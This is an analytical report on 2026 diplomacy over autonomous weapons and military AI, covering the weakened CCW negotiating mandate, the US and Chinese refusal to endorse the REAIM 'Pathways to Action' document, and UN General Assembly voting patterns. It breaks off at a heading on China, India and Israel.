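The group adopted the report by consensus that night, so the states that wanted stronger rules accepted it too. They had reason to, since a weak agreed text could serve as a basis for negotiations, while a failed session would have let opponents argue that the subject was not ready. But the report contained no agreed prohibitions. According to the Red Cross's working paper, as reported by 日本時事新聞, the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law.

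### Three plans for the next mandate

By November governments had three main proposals before them for what the expert group should do next.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol within a year. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements while drafting the protocol, without another round of discussion first.

Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, proposed two years of treaty talks. He was due to chair the conference committee that would handle the mandate, so his draft of 23 October was the obvious candidate for a compromise. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the draft came shortly before a General Assembly committee voted 163 to five to move to negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. His reports follow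 the talks more closely than most press coverage, but they take the campaigners' side.

The United States responded on 4 November with a five-year plan for a non-binding text. It argued in a working paper that governments could apply such a text immediately, without waiting for ratification, and update it as technology and military practice changed. It added that properly used autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

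| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the 2027 annual meeting | 25 |
| Peru's ambassador | A new protocol | Draft to the 2028 annual meeting | 30 over two years |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 50 over five years |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument of undecided status | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 20 over two years |

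The American point about ratification is fair, since a protocol finished in 2028 would still have had to wait for twenty states to accept it. But if the main attraction of a voluntary text is speed, it is odd to allow three years for a first version when Peru's ambassador was offering a complete draft treaty in two.

The seven states' plan would have given negotiators only 25 days to settle prohibitions on which the expert group had failed to agree in three years, and they would still have needed consensus. A short deadline can force reluctant governments to decide, but they may let the talks fail rather than agree.

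### Russia blocks the agenda

When the conference began on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda over observers' speaking rights, the same issue it had used to hold up the annual meeting two years earlier.

The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. According to the final document, this prevented them from formally reviewing how the convention and its protocols were working, as a Review Conference normally does. They also failed to agree on the introductory part of the final declaration. The document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons, according to 日本時事新聞.

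Talks on autonomous weapons went ahead in closed sessions, so campaigners and reporters could no longer watch governments object. They had to work out what happened in the decisive hours from draft texts and from what diplomats told them in the corridors. Russia may have wanted this secrecy or merely accepted it.

Supporters of a treaty were still in a strong position at midweek, at least by number of states. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 states more loosely, as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The looser description is safer because a government that is open to negotiations may want a very narrow protocol, as China does, or may just not want to block them. Even so, a clear majority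 backed Schialer's two-year plan, and about a dozen states supported the one-year version.

### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

The text then weakened in stages from Thursday evening to Saturday morning. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the successive wordings. The table shows these wordings beside the ambassador's original plan.

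| When | Proposed task | What the change gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Agreement that there would be negotiations, and that they would aim at a treaty |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | A clear commitment to new rules, which would now follow only "where appropriate" |
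| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A fully binding result |
| Later that night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption that the result would be a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any promise that part of the result would be binding |
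| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate", and any mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Diplomats usually use square brackets to mark words that some government has not accepted. The brackets that appeared around the text on Thursday turned the plan's two main commitments into options that were still open to negotiation. Delegates also argued over what a new text should do. The draft now suggested that the new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, and would add rules only "where necessary". This was close to the American and Russian view that the law was already adequate.

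Friday's "framework protocol" puzzled many people in the room because the CCW is itself a framework treaty, and nobody seemed sure how a framework inside a framework would work. The term soon became simply "protocol", which was clearer, but the concessions then resumed. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report written that evening, supports this part of Løvold's chronology. Reuters had seen a draft under which states would "progressively develop further rules", and reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor with objections and small amendments.

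The supporters made their largest concession before the last exchange, when they gave up every assurance that the result would be binding. At 2:00 they still had a process called a negotiation and a commitment that its result would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and the phrases disappeared within an hour and a half.

#### Why one verb mattered

"Elaborate" can mean as much as "negotiate". In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments negotiated one. But that committee's mandate named a convention as the goal. The CCW's new mandate has the softer verb and an undefined goal, so a delegation that wants to avoid bargaining over legal commitments can say it never agreed to do so.

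The word "negotiate" also mattered politically. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for negotiations to begin by 2026. If the decision had contained the word, supporters could have announced that they had met his deadline, and Russia would have found it harder to describe later sessions as mere discussion. These consequences are the most likely reason for Russia's refusal, although Russia has not confirmed this.

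The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind. Some delegates thought this was a tactic. A diplomat who claims to have no authority to compromise can leave the other side to make all the concessions, and the claim is hard to check. The claim may equally have been true. Either way, the majority had to choose between accepting Russia's wording and making no decision.

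Brazil was one of the seven countries that had asked for a protocol within a year, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued for accepting, telling Reuters on Friday that states could not leave "with empty hands". If the conference had ended without a mandate, the expert group would have had no task after 2026. Supporters of a treaty could then have turned to another forum with a clearer case that the CCW had failed, but they decided against that, at least for now.

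### What the parties adopted

The adopted decision does not contain the word "negotiate". Its operative phrase is "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". 日本時事新聞 sets out the terms from the final document, numbered CCW/CONF.VII/11:

- **Task:** the expert group is to write an instrument, without prejudging its nature, that specifies which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out.
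- **Questions to examine:** how existing law applies, what measures would help states to follow it, and whether they need to codify or develop it further.
- **Legal status:** the group's report must include a recommendation on the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.
- **Decisions:** the group works, and adopts its report, by consensus.
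- **Meetings:** ten days a year in Geneva. The 2027 sessions are on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September.
- **Reporting:** the chair briefs the CCW's annual meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the group submits its report to the annual meeting in 2028.

The conference also endorsed the elements in the September report, which the group will use as its starting point. It added one full-time post to the convention's small support unit. The meetings will cost an estimated $348,700, so money is unlikely to be why the conference allowed only ten days of them.

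### Did the United States obstruct or seek a compromise?

Most accounts blame both the United States and Russia. JURIST attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including these two, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names them together. Løvold describes them gradually weakening the text in November, as they had in September.

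Other evidence puts more of the responsibility on Russia. Campaigners complained of obstruction "largely by Russia", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Russia blocked the agenda and, by Løvold's own account, raised the last objections, to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States had at least proposed that governments write something, and had included dates in its proposal. Reuters saw American and Russian delegates gathered around the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, as Friday's deadline approached. This could have been an attempt at compromise or joint resistance.

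The two versions are compatible. The United States could look for wording everyone would accept while ruling out a binding treaty in advance. It also had little need to object in the final hours, because Russia was already doing so. Because the sessions were closed, outsiders cannot say whether Washington would have accepted the 2:00 text, which used the word "negotiate" but left the legal status open. The American working paper suggests that Washington would have found the mention of prohibitions hard to accept.

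The United States did not get everything it wanted either. It had asked for a text that was non-binding from the start, with a first version at the end of 2029. The adopted mandate keeps a protocol possible and sets an earlier deadline of 2028. This counts against Løvold's conclusion that both powers got what they had sought, which fits Russia better than the United States.

### Is the new mandate progress?

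Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reported that the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

The strongest evidence for their view is that the expert group has to produce something different now. In 2021 the group was asked to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument". Now it must write the instrument itself and recommend whether that instrument should be binding. Russia and the United States can no longer keep the question of a treaty off the group's agenda, and they have agreed to a date by which the group should answer it.

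The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and called the result a missed opportunity. It still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. It was somewhat encouraged that an overwhelming number of states had spoken in favour of negotiations.

Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". In October it had urged states to reject any mandate without a specified outcome, which it said would be a "meaningless waste of resources". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the parties had put the problem off for two more years.

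The critics are right about the legal substance. The mandate doesn't require any prohibitions, and the consensus rule gives opponents at least two more chances to stop a treaty. They can block a recommendation for a protocol in the expert group's report, and if one gets through, they can object again when the parties consider it in 2028. The group also has only 20 days of meetings to write a complete instrument, which is less than it had for the elements (30 days) and less than any of the three rival plans would have provided.

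"Meaningless" goes too far, however, because a finished text with precise duties would be more useful than a list of elements, both to governments that want to adopt voluntary rules and to any group of states that later decides to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Whether the group can produce such a text depends largely on whether it can restore the provisions it lost in September. Governments will have their first chance to put human verification of targets back into the draft at the session that opens on 1 March 2027, though Russia and the United States could remove it again there.

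## Why did neither the United States nor China endorse the 2026 REAIM document?

Neither government seems to have given a public reason for declining to endorse "Pathways to Action" in A Coruña in February 2026, so any explanation rests mostly on what each had said and done before. The American refusal is easier to explain. The Trump administration opposed international norms on military AI in general, and a few months earlier it had voted against a UN resolution from the two governments that founded REAIM. China's refusal is harder to explain because it had rejected the previous summit's document mainly over a passage about nuclear weapons, and the 2026 text has no such passage.

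### How the summits began, and why Russia was absent

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM to widen the international discussion beyond autonomous weapons, according to RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025). They held the first summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. It drew 2,000 people from 100 countries, including representatives of 80 governments, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023). South Korea hosted the second in September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts.

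Russia has played no part in the summits. TechSpot reported that the organisers did not invite it to The Hague. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* attributes Russia's exclusion from Seoul to the invasion of Ukraine. Russia was also absent from A Coruña, though it is unclear whether Spain had invited it.

Russia's missing endorsements are therefore weak evidence of what it thinks of the documents. It would probably have declined to endorse them anyway, since it rejects common standards of human control.

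### Three documents, and who endorsed them

| Summit and document | What states are asked to do | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023: "Call to Action" (25 points) | Learn about the risks, share good practice, write national strategies | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024: "Blueprint for Action" (20 points) | Accept common principles, including human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | 61 | Endorsed | Declined |
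| A Coruña, 2026: "Pathways to Action" (21 recommendations) | Put the principles into practice through testing, legal reviews, record-keeping and exchanges | 35 on 5 February, 40 by 26 February, 45 by 5 July | Declined | Declined |

China does not refuse REAIM documents on principle, as its endorsement at The Hague in 2023 shows. Reuters reported that endorsement at the time, and Lee repeated it in 2024 in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. Some later press reports blur this record. In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report from A Coruña, Waldersee (2026) writes that about 60 nations, "excluding China", endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the two earlier summits, but China was absent only from the Seoul endorsement.

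Counts of the 2023 endorsements vary slightly. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gives 57, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, while Courthouse News reported 60, with another 20 countries at the summit not yet signed up. For the Seoul summit, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Foreign Ministry, gives 61. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* puts attendance at 96 countries, so about a third of the participants did not endorse even the best-supported text.

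The drop in endorsements in 2026 was smaller than first reported. Ten more states had joined by early July, bringing the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) to 45, still 16 fewer than in Seoul. Some governments had probably needed more time to approve the text.

The share of participants that endorsed the document is harder to work out. Waldersee counted 85 countries at the summit, but Spain's Foreign Ministry reported more than 80 delegations "from countries and international organisations" in *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026). If the 85 included organisations, which could not endorse as states, fewer governments declined than the usual comparison implies.

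### What "Pathways to Action" asks for

Spain wanted the third summit to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to its Foreign Ministry's *Summit 2026*. The resulting text has seven introductory paragraphs and 21 recommendations, although Reuters counted 20 principles.

Suppose an army buys software that ranks possible targets for its officers. In Pathways to Action, REAIM recommends that the army take several steps before using it:

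- consider a risk assessment, and update it as the software and the battlefield change
- test the software for the particular use the army has in mind
- carry out a legal review
- train the officers, including in what the software cannot do

Once the software is in use, the army should keep records that let investigators reconstruct a decision, and it should have a way to report incidents. The government is encouraged to name a responsible official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". The software should support human judgment, not replace it.

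Governments should also build trust in one another. The suggested steps, all voluntary, include sharing their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, visiting each other's centres of expertise, and considering crisis-communication arrangements, so that a malfunction is less likely to lead to a war.

These requests go further than the earlier ones. The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) mostly recognised problems and invited states to study them. It even warned that adopting AI too slowly could put a military at a disadvantage. The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) set out principles, such as human responsibility for the effects of AI, and encouraged legal reviews, but said little about how to carry out the principles.

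A government that endorses the 2026 text is easier to hold to its commitments. A member of parliament can ask whether the defence ministry has appointed the official or kept the records, but hardly anyone can test whether a state has "recognised" a risk. Sharing review methods could also reveal how carefully a country checks its weapons.

Yet the text leaves states some discretion. Many recommendations begin with firm verbs such as "ensure" or "conduct", but others ask states only to "consider" risk assessments, "encourage" clear chains of command, and share information "where consistent with national security". Because the document isn't binding, a government could endorse it and change very little.

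The hosts could not have made the document much stricter without losing some of their own supporters. In A Coruña, Jeroen van der Vlugt, the chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said the rule that a person must trigger each weapon was outdated, even for conventional systems (Ermert, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Spain's chief of defence staff, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, called a "human in the loop" a "non-negotiable" requirement in a speech (Revista Española de Defensa, *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace*, 2026). The two may have meant different things, since López Calderón was mainly talking about who is accountable. The final text calls for an "appropriate" degree of human involvement, which avoids the question.

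### The United States: an objection to the forum more than the text

The United States stated its position most clearly in October 2025, when it voted against a different document, the General Assembly resolution on military AI sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* quotes the official US explanation that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI and American troops. The United States also said that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

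The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and accepted "any lawful use" of AI. Its new National Defense Strategy, also released in the weeks before the summit, dismissed the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. Just Security concluded from this, before the summit opened, that the administration had no interest in building international norms.

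None of these statements mentions Pathways to Action, so applying them to it is an inference. I think it is a strong one, because the same countries founded the summit and introduced the resolution, and both dealt with the same subject.

The document's content is a weaker explanation. The Pentagon's directive already has similar rules on testing and human judgment, so the United States could have endorsed most of the recommendations without changing its practice. But the Pentagon was about to rewrite the directive, and if the United States had endorsed the document, critics could have judged the new version against it, even though the document was voluntary.

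Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang offered another explanation, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Jin thinks the United States fears that rules would erode its technological lead, and prefers to write them with a small circle of allies that excludes China. The first claim is plausible, but the second fits the facts poorly, because the United States declined to join such a group at A Coruña. Most of the states that endorsed the document there are American allies, and China is not among them.

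#### The Political Declaration

The Biden administration had built a group of this kind. At the 2023 summit in The Hague it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of ten voluntary measures on matters such as legal reviews, testing and training. By November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported, 45 countries had joined, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. The number soon rose to 47, according to Vergun's article for the Pentagon's news service, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

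The participating states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups. Just Security reports that the process stopped in 2025, after the change of US administration. States can still follow the ten measures on their own, but the United States no longer convenes meetings about them.

In ending that work, Trump's officials dropped a voluntary arrangement that the United States had designed itself and that China had never joined, which suggests that they objected to more than rules negotiated with rivals. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that the administration still opposed setting AI frameworks through international governing bodies, but a senior State Department official said that conversations with allies were continuing.

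### China: the nuclear passage explains 2024, but not 2026

In Seoul, China objected mainly to the fifth point of the Blueprint, according to Just Security. That point called human control "especially crucial" for all actions that inform and carry out decisions about using nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* linked China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint to earlier American complaints that Beijing would not make a commitment on AI and nuclear weapons.

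Pathways to Action does not mention nuclear weapons at all. If the passage had been China's only problem, China could have returned in 2026.

China's objection to the Blueprint may have remained an indirect obstacle. The new text describes itself as "building on" the Blueprint and invites states to raise awareness of its principles in their defence industries. China would therefore have been endorsing a plan to carry out a document it had rejected. Chinese officials have not given this as their reason, but it is more specific than most of the obstacles commentators suggest.

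Li Chijiang, a deputy head of arms control at the foreign ministry, led the Chinese delegation in A Coruña and spoke in general terms. According to the ministry's account, translated by Geopolitechs, Li urged countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control and support the UN's role in governing military AI. He also said China would not join an arms race. The account does not explain why China did not endorse the document.

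Jin suggested that China did not endorse the document because it finds "responsible use" too vague, sees no mechanism to offset the lead of countries that adopted AI early, fears that the framework would lock in Western dominance, and wants freedom to develop its own systems while it catches up. Jin was writing for a Beijing newspaper, not speaking for the government, though his arguments fit familiar Chinese positions.

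The complaint about vagueness is hard to reconcile with China's endorsement of an even vaguer text in 2023. The complaint about unequal technology is stronger, but the 2026 text partly addresses it by recognising "existing asymmetries" and recommending training, technology cooperation and regional centres for developing countries. The wish for freedom to develop weapons is the most convincing of Jin's reasons, because it became more relevant as the documents grew more specific.

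China's preference for the UN probably also contributed. In 2023 it recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, but it also endorsed the summit's document. By 2026 the UN had its own process on military AI, and China could take part there without accepting a text others had drafted. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, presented Chinese proposals at the UN's informal exchanges that June, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

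The American refusal left China less exposed to criticism for its own. When the United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 and China did not, headlines singled China out. In 2026 they named both countries. But China had been willing to take that criticism in 2024, so it could have declined again even if the United States had endorsed the 2026 document.

### Why did other governments hold back?

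#### Tension between the United States and Europe

Several attendees and delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This is direct evidence, though the sources are unnamed, and it concerns the decisions of smaller states rather than those of the United States or China.

Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that a government unsure how its relations with Washington will develop may avoid signing principles that Washington could later oppose. They also note that the American and Chinese delegations were substantially smaller than in Seoul. RSIS mentions disputes over Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies, as well as the fear in early 2026 that the United States might annex Greenland, which belongs to NATO member Denmark.

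The list of endorsements gives this explanation some support. By July, 24 of NATO's 32 members had endorsed the document. Besides the United States, those that had not were Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia or its ally Belarus and rely heavily on American protection, so they would have good reason not to annoy Washington over a voluntary document. They may also have wanted to avoid commitments that could limit them in a war with Russia, or may not have sent anyone who could sign.

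Denmark, however, endorsed the document despite being at the centre of the Greenland dispute. So did Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia, all of which depend on the United States for their security. Tension with Washington may have deterred some allies, but most signed.

#### Delay, firmer commitments and competition

Spain originally planned to hold the summit in the second half of 2025, and RSIS argues that governments lost some momentum during the delay. The delay cannot explain the American decision, because Trump took office in January 2025 and his officials were already voting against similar texts that autumn. But it meant the summit took place during the Greenland dispute, which may have led a few European countries not to sign.

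Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The comparison of the three documents supports her account. This discomfort would also explain why several later endorsements came within weeks, if ministries first had to check the recommendations against their own procedures.

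The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that rivals will ignore them and gain an advantage. This problem is less serious for the REAIM document than it would be for a treaty banning a useful weapon, because an army that tests its software and trains its officers will often fight better. But the records and legal reviews take time, and Brekelmans said in the same interview that Russia and China were "moving very fast".

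Some observers blamed the UN's new process for drawing attention away from the summits. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions to bring REAIM's ideas to more countries. Although this describes the sponsors' intentions, other governments could still decide that one discussion of military AI is enough and prefer the UN's, in which every member state takes part.

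### What the summit left out of its own experts' advice

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on REAIM at the 2023 summit to turn the summit's broad aims into practical guidance. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies ran the commission's secretariat (HCSS, 2024). The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. RSIS reads Pathways to Action as taking up two of the report's five core recommendations.

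| Global Commission's recommendation | Closest passage in Pathways to Action |
|---|---|
| Ground military AI in ethical principles and international law | Taken up |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Taken up |
| Conclude a binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control | None |
| Create a permanent mechanism for dialogue | Voluntary seminars, visits and crisis-communication arrangements |
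| Build a central network of experts to spread knowledge | Regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and lists of contact points |

RSIS thinks states avoided the dialogue mechanism and the expert network because new institutions cost money. But the summit kept looser versions of both, which governments can set up without a permanent body, so the gap is narrower than a count of two out of five suggests.

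The 2026 document omitted the nuclear recommendation entirely. RSIS finds this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That explains why there was no call for a treaty, but not why the summit also dropped the non-binding wording from Seoul, which the United States, Britain and France had all endorsed. Spain may have left it out in the hope of winning China back. If so, the summit gave up its most important safeguard and China still did not endorse the document. Denise Garcia, a member of the commission, argued in A Coruña that a ban on using AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons should be a red line.

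### Will there be a fourth summit?

The A Coruña summit ended without a host for the next one, and by late February 2026 RSIS saw no indication of a summit in 2027. But the summit document addresses "upcoming REAIM hosts", so its drafters expected the series to continue.

Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to carry on whether or not the United States and China take part, and to take over some of the training work that the Political Declaration once supported. UNIDIR (2026) was more cautious. Its director, Robin Geiss, said REAIM had reached "an inflection point", and the institute warned that the summits and the growing UN processes would have to complement each other for governments to use limited resources well.

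Just Security wrote before the summit that if the CCW's next mandate fell short of full treaty negotiations, there would be loud calls for a treaty through the General Assembly, and REAIM might then become a lower priority. The mandate that the CCW's parties adopted in November 2026 does not mention negotiations, so a host for REAIM may now be harder to find, since diplomats from smaller countries can attend only a limited number of meetings.

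RSIS recommends that any fourth summit focus on practical safeguards and not produce an outcome document. Hosts would lose their simplest measure of political support, but the United States and China could attend without having to publicly accept or reject a text.

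## What has the General Assembly achieved by majority vote?

The General Assembly has kept autonomous weapons and military AI on the UN's agenda, commissioned a report on each and convened two meetings open to every state. It has made no binding rules and started no treaty negotiations. All of its resolutions on these subjects passed despite Russia's votes against them, but the majority still could not make the CCW act. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for the CCW to move to negotiations. Three weeks later, the CCW's parties dropped the word "negotiate" because Russia would not accept it.

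### Autonomous weapons: stronger texts, the same majority

Austria introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in the autumn of 2023. Resolution 78/241 asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to collect governments' views and report on them. It also put autonomous weapons on the next session's agenda, as Stop Killer Robots noted. Supporters therefore did not have to argue again over whether the Assembly should discuss the subject, which Russia wanted to keep in the CCW.

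Guterres published the report in the summer of 2024. That autumn the Assembly passed resolution 79/62, which convened informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* describes them as the first talks on autonomous weapons to include all states. The more than 60 UN members that have not joined the CCW could take part on equal terms, but the consultations had no power to adopt a text.

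Resolution 80/57 of December 2025 returned the focus to the Geneva talks, calling for the expert group's draft to be finished "with a view to future negotiations". The October 2026 text was more direct, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", Løvold reports.

The Assembly asked for more each time, while the majority in favour hardly changed. In the First Committee, 164 states voted yes in 2023, 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The number fell in 2025 because only 169 states voted that year, compared with 177 in each of the others. The share in favour stayed between 91 and 93 per cent. Attendance also explains most differences between the committee and the full Assembly. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that yes votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo,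 Eswatini and Grenada raised the 2024 total from 161 in the committee to 166 in the full Assembly.

The majority that asked for a report in 2023 asked for negotiations three years later, which is a real gain. But not all of the 163 states that voted for the 2026 text want a treaty. The text refers to "an instrument", which could be voluntary, so a government that prefers guidelines could vote for it. At the Review Conference the next month, campaigners counted only 98 supporters of a binding instrument.

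Governments also used the committee's debate to state their demands in public shortly before the CCW talks moved behind closed doors. Norway asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations", and Egypt wanted a fixed deadline. Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW. The supporters retreated in November, when they accepted a mandate that met none of the three demands in full.

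The full Assembly had begun voting on the First Committee's texts by 4 December 2026. On that day the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported that the Assembly had adopted a Chinese proposal on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology. It is unclear whether the Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons, because such votes can come late in the month. It adopted resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023.

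### Military AI: a report and three days of talks

The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, sponsored the resolutions on military AI in general. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life. It asked the Secretary-General to gather views on the opportunities and risks, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons to avoid duplicating the CCW's discussions. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the draft also listed governments' concerns, including miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the technology to armed groups.

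The resulting report, published in 2025, was the first by a Secretary-General on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

Resolution 80/58 then convened informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) calls them the first of their kind under UN auspices in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Governments were to discuss the report's conclusions, existing and proposed rules, and "next steps". The resolution provided for only one meeting, so a second round would need a new decision.

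The full Assembly adopted 80/58 by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. Only 45 states had endorsed the REAIM document from A Coruña by July 2026, although the same two governments were behind both efforts. Part of the gap exists because fewer than half of the UN's members went to A Coruña. Endorsing the document also meant accepting recommendations on testing, record-keeping and legal reviews, whereas a vote for 80/58 committed a government only to further discussion. A large vote in New York therefore shows that governments want to talk about military AI, but is little guide to which limits they would accept.

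### How the great powers voted

The table shows full Assembly results for the 2025 resolutions and First Committee results for the others. "Not against" means a country voted for, abstained or did not vote. "For or absent" means it voted for or did not vote.

| Text | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (78/241) | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained | Against | Against | Abstained |
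| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (79/62) | 161–3–13 | For | Not against | Against | Not against | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (80/57) | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against | For or absent | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 (draft) | 163–5–9 | Against | Not against | Against | Not against | Against |
| Military AI, 2024 (79/239) | 165–2–6 | For | For or absent | Against | Not against | Not against |
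| Military AI, 2025 (80/58) | 167–5–5 | Against | For | Against | For or absent | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (80/23) | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained | Against | Abstained | Against |

The United States, China and Russia did not all vote the same way on any of the seven texts. Of the three, only Russia never changed its vote. In 2023 its delegate, Belousov, announced votes against the resolution on autonomous weapons as a whole and against four of its paragraphs, according to the United Nations verbatim record.

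#### The American change of side

The United States supported both series of resolutions in 2024 and opposed both in 2025. Between the votes, Donald Trump returned to office and the Assembly changed the texts.

The new wording of resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons may partly explain American opposition, because it looked ahead to negotiations and the United States did not want a treaty. Changes in wording explain much less of the American opposition on military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the 2024 and 2025 resolutions as similar, and the main new element was a three-day meeting that could not adopt anything. The United States officially objected to global governance of AI as such.

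Votes on other subjects show a similar pattern. In February 2026 the Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, AP (2026) reported. The panel has no power over any army. In October the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which 178 states supported. Governments had adopted that resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The Trump administration was already in office in 2025, so American opposition seems to have widened during 2026 to texts that the same administration had let through a year before.

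The change left the United States as the only NATO member to vote against 80/57 and 80/58, although Poland and Turkey abstained on 80/57, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States voted with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi on both.

Each resolution had a margin of more than 150 votes with or without the United States, so losing its support did not affect the results. But the US armed forces are adopting AI faster than any other country's, and the majority would need US consent a year later in the CCW.

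#### China, India and Israel

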